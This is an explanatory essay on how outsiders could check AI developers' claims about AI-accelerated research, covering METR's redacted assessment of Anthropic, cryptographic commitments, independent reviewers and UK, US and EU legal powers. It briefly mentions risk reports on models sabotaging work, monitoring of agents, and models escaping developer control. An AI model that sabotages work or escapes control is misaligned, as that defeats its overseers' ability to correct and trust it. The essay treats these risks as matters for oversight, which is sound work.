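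Secrecy can also delay a response from governments, which need to know how fast developers are moving and why. Suppose publishing some figures would help one rival catch up by a month, while withholding them would delay rules for the whole industry by six months. Secrecy would then probably do more harm than good, even if the goal is to slow AI down. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the case for secrecy is clearly much stronger for a training method than for an overall growth rate.

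Anthropic has already accepted one leak of this kind. By letting METR announce that AI was probably the main cause of a doubling, it told every competitor that research agents are worth a lot of money. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them. That is reasonable for a first assessment, since Anthropic could have refused METR access, but it is a weaker excuse for removing figures that Anthropic could have made less precise.

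### Ranges, indexed figures and delay

A developer can rule out an explanation for its progress by disclosing only a wide range. Suppose it progresses at double the normal rate for a year, an 81-fold scaleup in the example from Anthropic's scaling policy, and discloses only that its training computing power grew between twofold and fivefold. Efficiency must then have grown between 16-fold (81 ÷ 5) and 40-fold (81 ÷ 2). On the policy's logarithmic scale, this is 2.5 to 3.4 times the normal threefold annual rate of algorithmic progress. Readers would know that better methods had caused most of the acceleration, without competitors learning the size of any training run.

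A developer can also hide the size of its computing power by publishing an index, with one year set to 100 and later years reported relative to it, such as 300 and then 900. Competitors learn how fast its computing power grew but not how much it had. However, if the actual figure for any one year leaks, anyone can work out all the others.

OpenAI worked around confidentiality by publishing how well its models predict text from its own codebase. Competitors don't have that text, so they can't score their own models on it to see how far behind they are. But independent researchers can't rerun the test either. Anthropic could probably publish similar results without teaching anyone how to train a model.

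Ranges and indexes don't help much in showing who had an idea, and a description of a training method that is safe to publish is too vague to test. Waiting to publish can help, because a method loses its value once competitors have found it themselves or moved on to something better. Anthropic has released several newer models since Mythos Preview, so it would probably lose less by explaining that advance now than in April. It might still lose something, since developers can keep using a good method for years.

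Late evidence helps in judging whether a developer told the truth, and therefore how far to trust its next claim, but it helps much less in deciding what to do now. If Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old rate, a year's delay leaves the public behind by what used to be two years of progress.

### Reviewers who can read the secrets

A reviewer who is allowed to say that a document has redactions, as METR was, can keep readers from mistaking a partial account for a full one. But a developer can avoid redactions by leaving evidence out of the document. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A reviewer therefore also needs the right to see the evidence the developer relied on and to comment on what is missing.

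Reviewers can more easily judge what a developer has withheld if they read the public and private versions side by side. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided both redacted and unredacted drafts of an earlier report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR later learned from the same kind of comparison how close Anthropic's private estimate was to 2. But METR warned in 2025 that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

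A second team could check METR's judgment by reading the same evidence. Each team should write down its estimate before seeing the other's, and ideally they should start with different expectations. If METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration and a team of sceptical economists says 75%, readers have much less reason to worry about METR's judgment. If the economists say 30%, the evidence doesn't support a confident answer. Developers can let in more than one group. METR and Redwood Research have already worked together inside OpenAI to test how it monitors its agents, and Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture.

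Adding reviewers would not correct for a misleading file, because it would mislead them all in the same way. Reviewers might also agree on every number but interpret them differently. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues in *When AI Builds AI* that new data may not settle disputes over automated research, because people start from different assumptions about how research works. A team that thinks progress depends mostly on computing power will give agents less credit than one that thinks it depends mostly on labour. CSET still considers better access to such data valuable.

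Each additional reviewer is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes they got no sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security. If each reviewer had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one among five reviewers would be almost 10%. That is a good reason to have two or three reviewers rather than ten, but not to have only one.

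### Confidential access for officials

Officials could read the evidence without publishing it. Byrne (2026), who chairs the UK parliamentary committee that asked for METR's full text, argues that a good reason not to publish material is not a reason to refuse to show it to the committee in confidence. Confidential access is a fair test of Anthropic's stated reason, because a company that worries only about competitors should be willing to show its evidence to people who won't pass it on, if they can keep it safe.

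Officials could also compare companies, which competitors can't easily do. Cotra writes that sharing detailed information privately with a competitor is very difficult, socially and legally, and that attempts at a private programme for sharing evidence between labs have run into trouble. If OpenAI and Anthropic used agents about equally but only Anthropic's progress had sped up, an official with information from both companies would have good reason to doubt that agents caused the speedup.

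When officials see the redacted evidence confidentially, everyone else has to trust the government instead of METR. Officials may lack the expertise to interpret training data, and a government that wants its own companies to win has reasons to keep quiet. The public would gain more if officials published a short statement on whether METR's public account fairly describes the redacted evidence, which they could do without revealing any of it.

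### Figures fixed in advance

A developer can also commit to a figure now and reveal it later, using a cryptographic commitment. One way to do this is with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that gives the same string. Anthropic could write down its forecast for a future model, publish only the forecast's string, and release the forecast once the model is out. Anyone could then run the function on the forecast and check that the strings match.

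The file also has to contain a long random number. If it contained only a speedup between 1.00 and 3.00, a competitor could run the function on all 201 possible values and see which one gave the published string.

Commitments would be particularly useful for baselines. Anthropic's early warning threshold depends on the rate of progress that the company "would otherwise expect", and it can currently choose that rate after seeing the results. If it committed each January to the rate it expected without AI, it could not later adjust that rate to keep the speedup below 2.

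A commitment proves when a developer chose a figure, but it doesn't prove that the figure is true. A developer could also publish commitments to ten different forecasts and reveal only the most accurate one, or refuse to reveal a forecast that turned out badly. An evaluator could prevent both by accepting only one forecast per model, keeping a copy and publishing it on an agreed date.

A developer can go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a fact about numbers without revealing them, for example that training computing power grew less than fivefold. But the proof covers only the numbers the developer entered, so someone still has to check them against the real training runs. No calculation on those numbers can establish whether a person or an AI agent had a research idea.

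### Statements by former staff

People who have left a developer may know who made an important advance, and they no longer depend on the company for a salary. A former researcher could say, without explaining any training method, whether a published figure matches what they saw. Their accounts would be most useful for establishing who deserves credit, because documents may record who ran an experiment but not who suggested it in conversation.

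Former staff have their own interests, however. Many keep shares in the company and gain if investors believe in the speedup, while others leave after a dispute and may want to damage the company. Confidentiality agreements can prevent them from giving the details others need to check their account, so their silence is also poor evidence that a claim is true. Their knowledge also goes out of date quickly, since agents may have improved a great deal within six months of their departure.

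A specific statement is therefore stronger evidence than a general one. Former colleagues can confirm or deny "My team had this idea before we had the agent", whereas "the speedup is hype" is only an opinion. Either statement is more believable when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when a former employee who still holds Anthropic shares says the company exaggerated.

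## Who can compel disclosure or punish a false claim

On 27 November 2026, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's assessment. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, would accept the missing material in another form and wanted to know the basis for each redaction. He gave Anthropic until 4 December.

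Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026) wrote that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, but accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. White justified all the redactions on the same general grounds, commercial sensitivity and the risk of helping rivals. Byrne (2026) replied within hours and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

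The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious safety incidents. Senior staff from the four companies attended on 13 October. METR published its assessment three weeks later, so the members could not ask about it.

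### Parliament's power over a foreign company

Under the standing orders of the House of Commons, a select committee can send for "persons, papers and records". If someone refuses, the House can find them in contempt, but it has not fined anyone since 1666. In 2019 it admonished Dominic Cummings, a political strategist, for refusing to give evidence to a committee, and three months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

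A committee also can't enforce an order abroad. It could summon White, who runs Anthropic's British office, but a regional manager may not have access to METR's full text.

A Commons committee has overcome this problem once. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before the committee investigating Facebook. The committee then learned that Ted Kramer, an American software founder who was suing Facebook, was visiting London with internal Facebook documents on his laptop. It ordered him to hand them over, and he did. A court in California had sealed the documents, but the committee published many of them within weeks.

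That episode might make Anthropic wary of Byrne's offer of confidentiality. Parliamentary privilege protects what a committee publishes, so Anthropic would have no legal remedy if members later decided to publish the evidence. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members read the report in its London office without taking a copy.

For now, the committee's main leverage is publicity and Anthropic's wish to stay on good terms with the British government. White mentions Anthropic's work with the AI Security Institute and says the company looks forward to more.

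### A subpoena from Congress

The US Congress has much more power over Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena the company, ordering it to produce documents or testify. Mowshowitz supports the idea and wants Congress to see the full METR report and learn whatever else Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, know.

Congress has a strong legal case for a subpoena, because it can investigate any subject on which it could pass a law, and a company has no general right to withhold trade secrets from it. Defying a subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, though the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Witnesses who knowingly lie under oath also commit a crime, whether they exaggerate the speedup or play it down. A committee could ask Amodei for Anthropic's internal monthly estimates of its progress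 multiplier and the names of the staff who disagreed.

The obstacle is political, because the majority party controls nearly all subpoenas. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its security incidents. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. Democrats wrote to Anthropic about its own incidents, and in a follow-up letter the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company was unwilling to provide the requested information. Companies can refuse members of Congress who have no subpoena, much as Byrne was refused.

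If Congress subpoenaed Anthropic alone, other developers would learn that it is safer never to invite an evaluator, since the redacted evidence is in a report only because Anthropic gave METR access. Subpoenaing METR, which also knows what Anthropic redacted, would be worse, because no developer could then rely on an evaluator's promise of confidentiality. Congress could avoid both problems by demanding the same records from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including records that no evaluator has seen.

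### What counts as a false statement to investors

US securities law lets investors sue over false claims, and Anthropic became more exposed to such suits when it sold shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly.

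Claims made elsewhere, such as in a blog post or interview, come under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud. The rule also applies to private companies like OpenAI when they sell shares. But an investor who sues under it must prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, which is much harder.

If a prospectus said "AI makes our research twice as fast", the company would probably first defend the claim as puffery, praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Courts would very likely accept that defense for "AI makes us much faster", and perhaps for Koray Kavukcuoglu's remark that recursive self-improvement was a major factor at Google DeepMind, but a figure such as "twice as fast" is harder to dismiss as puffery.

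The company could then argue that the sentence is an opinion, since nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without AI. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. If a developer told investors "we believe AI has doubled our rate of progress", an investor would have a reasonable case if the only basis was an emoji poll on Slack, but almost none if METR's assessment supported the claim.

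Proving the sentence false would be the hardest part. Even with its access to Anthropic, METR could only narrow the rate to between about 1.3 and 3 times the old one. A court could hardly find "twice" untrue on that evidence, unless internal documents showed that the company believed the true figure was much lower.

A 1995 law shields a public company from private lawsuits over a prediction if the company labels it as a prediction and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the company knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a developer going public has less protection when it predicts fully automated research than one that is already listed. Courts may still find that specific warnings next to a forecast kept it from misleading anyone. "AI makes our research twice as fast" is a claim about the present, so the 1995 law would not protect it whether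 the developer is going public or already listed.

### Past cases over exaggerated AI

The US authorities have acted several times against what people call AI washing, but over much simpler lies:

- In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Delphia had said that it used clients' data in AI that picked investments, and it had not.
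- In January 2025, the SEC found that the restaurant technology company Presto Automation had misled investors about an AI system that took drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to help with most orders. Presto paid no fine.
- In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. He had raised over $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. The prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere did it by hand.

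In each of these cases, an investigator could find out whether the AI did the job by watching it work or by questioning the people who did the job in its place. Anthropic's figure for merged code could be checked in a similar way, but two honest investigators could read the same records and disagree about whether AI had produced a twofold speedup. Securities law is therefore a fairly good reason to believe developers' specific activity figures, at least when they appear in a prospectus, and a weaker reason to believe their progress multipliers.

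### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing of 26 October is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI does AI research, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. This would be hard to prove false because it is a plan, not a claim about current speed. But Anthropic has told investors that acceleration matters to the value of their shares, so it could not easily argue later that a false figure for the speedup was immaterial.

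In the filing, Anthropic also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The risk section runs to 90 pages (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls some of the warnings among the most extreme in the history of IPOs.

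The length of the risk factors means little, because lawyers write them so that investors cannot later complain that they weren't warned, and an unnecessary warning does a company little harm. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

The statement most open to challenge is that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The federal appeals court that covers California has held, in cases against Alphabet and Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Faisal reports that Anthropic received METR's unredacted report on 22 October, before publishing the filing. If Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, as Cotra believes, "may imminently" was arguably too weak.

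But an investor who sued over this would probably lose. Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold is a matter of judgment, and even METR did not say definitely that it had. The investor would also need to have lost money because of the statement, and news that Anthropic was moving even faster might well have raised the share price.

Securities law does much less about understatement than about overstatement. Suppose someone buys shares at $100 in an offering because the company claims a twofold research speedup. The company later admits that the speedup was 1.2-fold, and the shares fall to $70. If $10 of that fall came from a drop in the whole market, the investor can recover about $20 a share. If the company had instead claimed 1.2-fold and the truth was twofold, the shares would probably have risen on the news, leaving the buyer with no loss to recover. Someone who sold shares too cheaply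 could sue under Rule 10b-5 but would have to prove intent or recklessness. Buyers might also be able to sue if faster progress brought a danger that the company had hidden, such as a government order to stop training.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and imposes extra duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow the safety framework the act requires them to publish.

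A sales pitch that says "AI makes our research twice as fast" would not normally fall under this ban, because the claim is about productivity and not catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

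An understatement is more likely to be covered, because developers use low estimates of the speedup to argue that they are safe. Anthropic's August statement that the speedup was "not yet" a factor of 2 appeared in a risk report and supported a conclusion about catastrophic risk. Brinsa treats the gap between that wording and the private estimate as the real story. If Anthropic had privately believed that the speedup was 4 and that this made a loss of control much more likely, California's attorney general could have had a case.

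On the known facts, the attorney general would have a weak case against Anthropic. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Anthropic's private estimate was just under 2, and METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low. The ban on misreporting compliance may not help either, because Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025. A false statement about the early warning threshold in its voluntary scaling policy would therefore not automatically break the law.

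The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. About 420 OpenAI researchers would use $1 million worth of AI in a day, at list prices, if each used October's median amount. The fine itself would not deter a company of that size, but a lawsuit by the state might.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Internal use includes running agents that do AI research. But the summaries only have to cover the risk, not the speed of research, and developers decide what to assess. The state keeps these summaries out of its public records.

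Developers may redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish under SB 53. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Byrne asked Anthropic for something similar. The rule does not apply to METR's assessment because SB 53 does not require that document.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has the strongest power to demand evidence. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the extra rules for the most capable ones, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk". Under Article 91, it can demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to source code.

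The Commission can already request some of the kinds of information that METR could not publish. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes the computing power used to train each model, and they must assess systemic risks that could arise from a model's development or use. The voluntary code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. The Commission could reasonably argue that it can't judge such an assessment without knowing how much research the agents do.

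A developer that posted "AI makes our research twice as fast" on its website would not breach the act, which does not regulate general publicity. If the developer gave the Commission the same figure in answer to a formal request, and the figure was incorrect or misleading, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The rule covers both overstatement and understatement, whether negligent or deliberate.

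The main legal doubt is whether the act covers models that a developer has not released. The act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and METR's estimate depends partly on internal models. But the act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Until a court decides, a developer could more easily resist questions about an internal model than about a released one that its staff also use.

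The Commission must also keep trade secrets confidential, so its powers would do little to help the public check a claim directly. The public could learn something from a decision to fine a developer for a misleading answer, but not from the absence of a fine, because outsiders would not know what the Commission had asked.

### Staff who report a false claim

Investigators often need someone inside a company to tell them which records to request. SB 53 protects employees who warn their managers or the authorities, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally.

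This gives little protection to a researcher who knows a published speedup is wrong. An engineer who runs training jobs probably isn't covered, and an inflated productivity figure is not a catastrophic risk. A safety team member who thinks a risk report hides how fast the models are improving has a much stronger claim to protection.

The SEC's whistleblower programme is more useful for an exaggeration aimed at investors. It is open to anyone with information about a securities violation, and pays 10% to 30% of the penalties when they exceed $1 million. SEC rules also forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the programme's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who complains only to a manager must rely on other laws. In the EU, the general whistleblower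 directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

None of these laws protects an employee who simply gives the figures to a journalist because the public ought to know them.

### Should developers have to report regularly?

No law described here requires a developer to report regularly on how much AI speeds up its research. In September, OpenAI wrote that transparency about risks and incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the public also needs to understand how AI drives research inside the labs. It has also called for published indicators of recursive self-improvement. Supporting such disclosure puts little burden on the company while it can choose the indicators itself, and a legal duty would take away much of that choice.

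Developers are also offering voluntary access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups that will work on the company's premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The groups are to assess whether OpenAI's models are aligned and how well its safeguards and monitoring work, so their reports may not cover research speed.

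Lawmakers could build on existing reporting requirements. California could add a few figures on research automation to the summaries it already receives. Anthropic is now a listed company, so it must also file quarterly financial reports that its chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify. If regulators required research figures in those reports, the executives would have good reason to check them. Such a rule would not apply to OpenAI while it stayed private, which is an argument for putting the requirement in an AI law instead.

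Amodei has proposed going beyond reporting. White's letter describes an essay he published in early December with five principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. To enforce a limit, a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. If the limit were 2, Anthropic would be at the limit on METR's comparison with the past but below it on the progress multiplier of 1.67. A limit would also give every developer a strong reason to understate its speed, so lawmakers would need penalties for understatement too.

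One objection to mandatory reports is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial questions. A requirement to report computing power, staff numbers and agent hours would be much safer from challenge, since these are plain facts. A requirement to publish AI's share of the acceleration would be easier to challenge, although readers most want to know that figure. Reporting to a regulator in confidence might reduce the problem but probably would not remove it.

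Penalties could also make developers' claims vaguer. A company that could be sued for saying "1.8 times" but not for saying "significantly faster" will choose the second. Anthropic's lawyers would prefer "not yet by a factor of 2" to an exact estimate. Lawmakers could address this by requiring a figure and a range, and by protecting developers from punishment for wrong estimates if they made them in good faith and kept records of how they reached them.

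The hardest objection to answer is that a national disclosure law does not cover developers in other countries. If American companies had to publish their research speed and Chinese companies did not, the Chinese companies would learn from the disclosures without revealing anything in return. This is a fairly strong argument against publishing details of training methods. It is a much weaker argument against confidential quarterly reports to a regulator on computing power, staff and the share of work that agents do, because the regulator can keep them secret.
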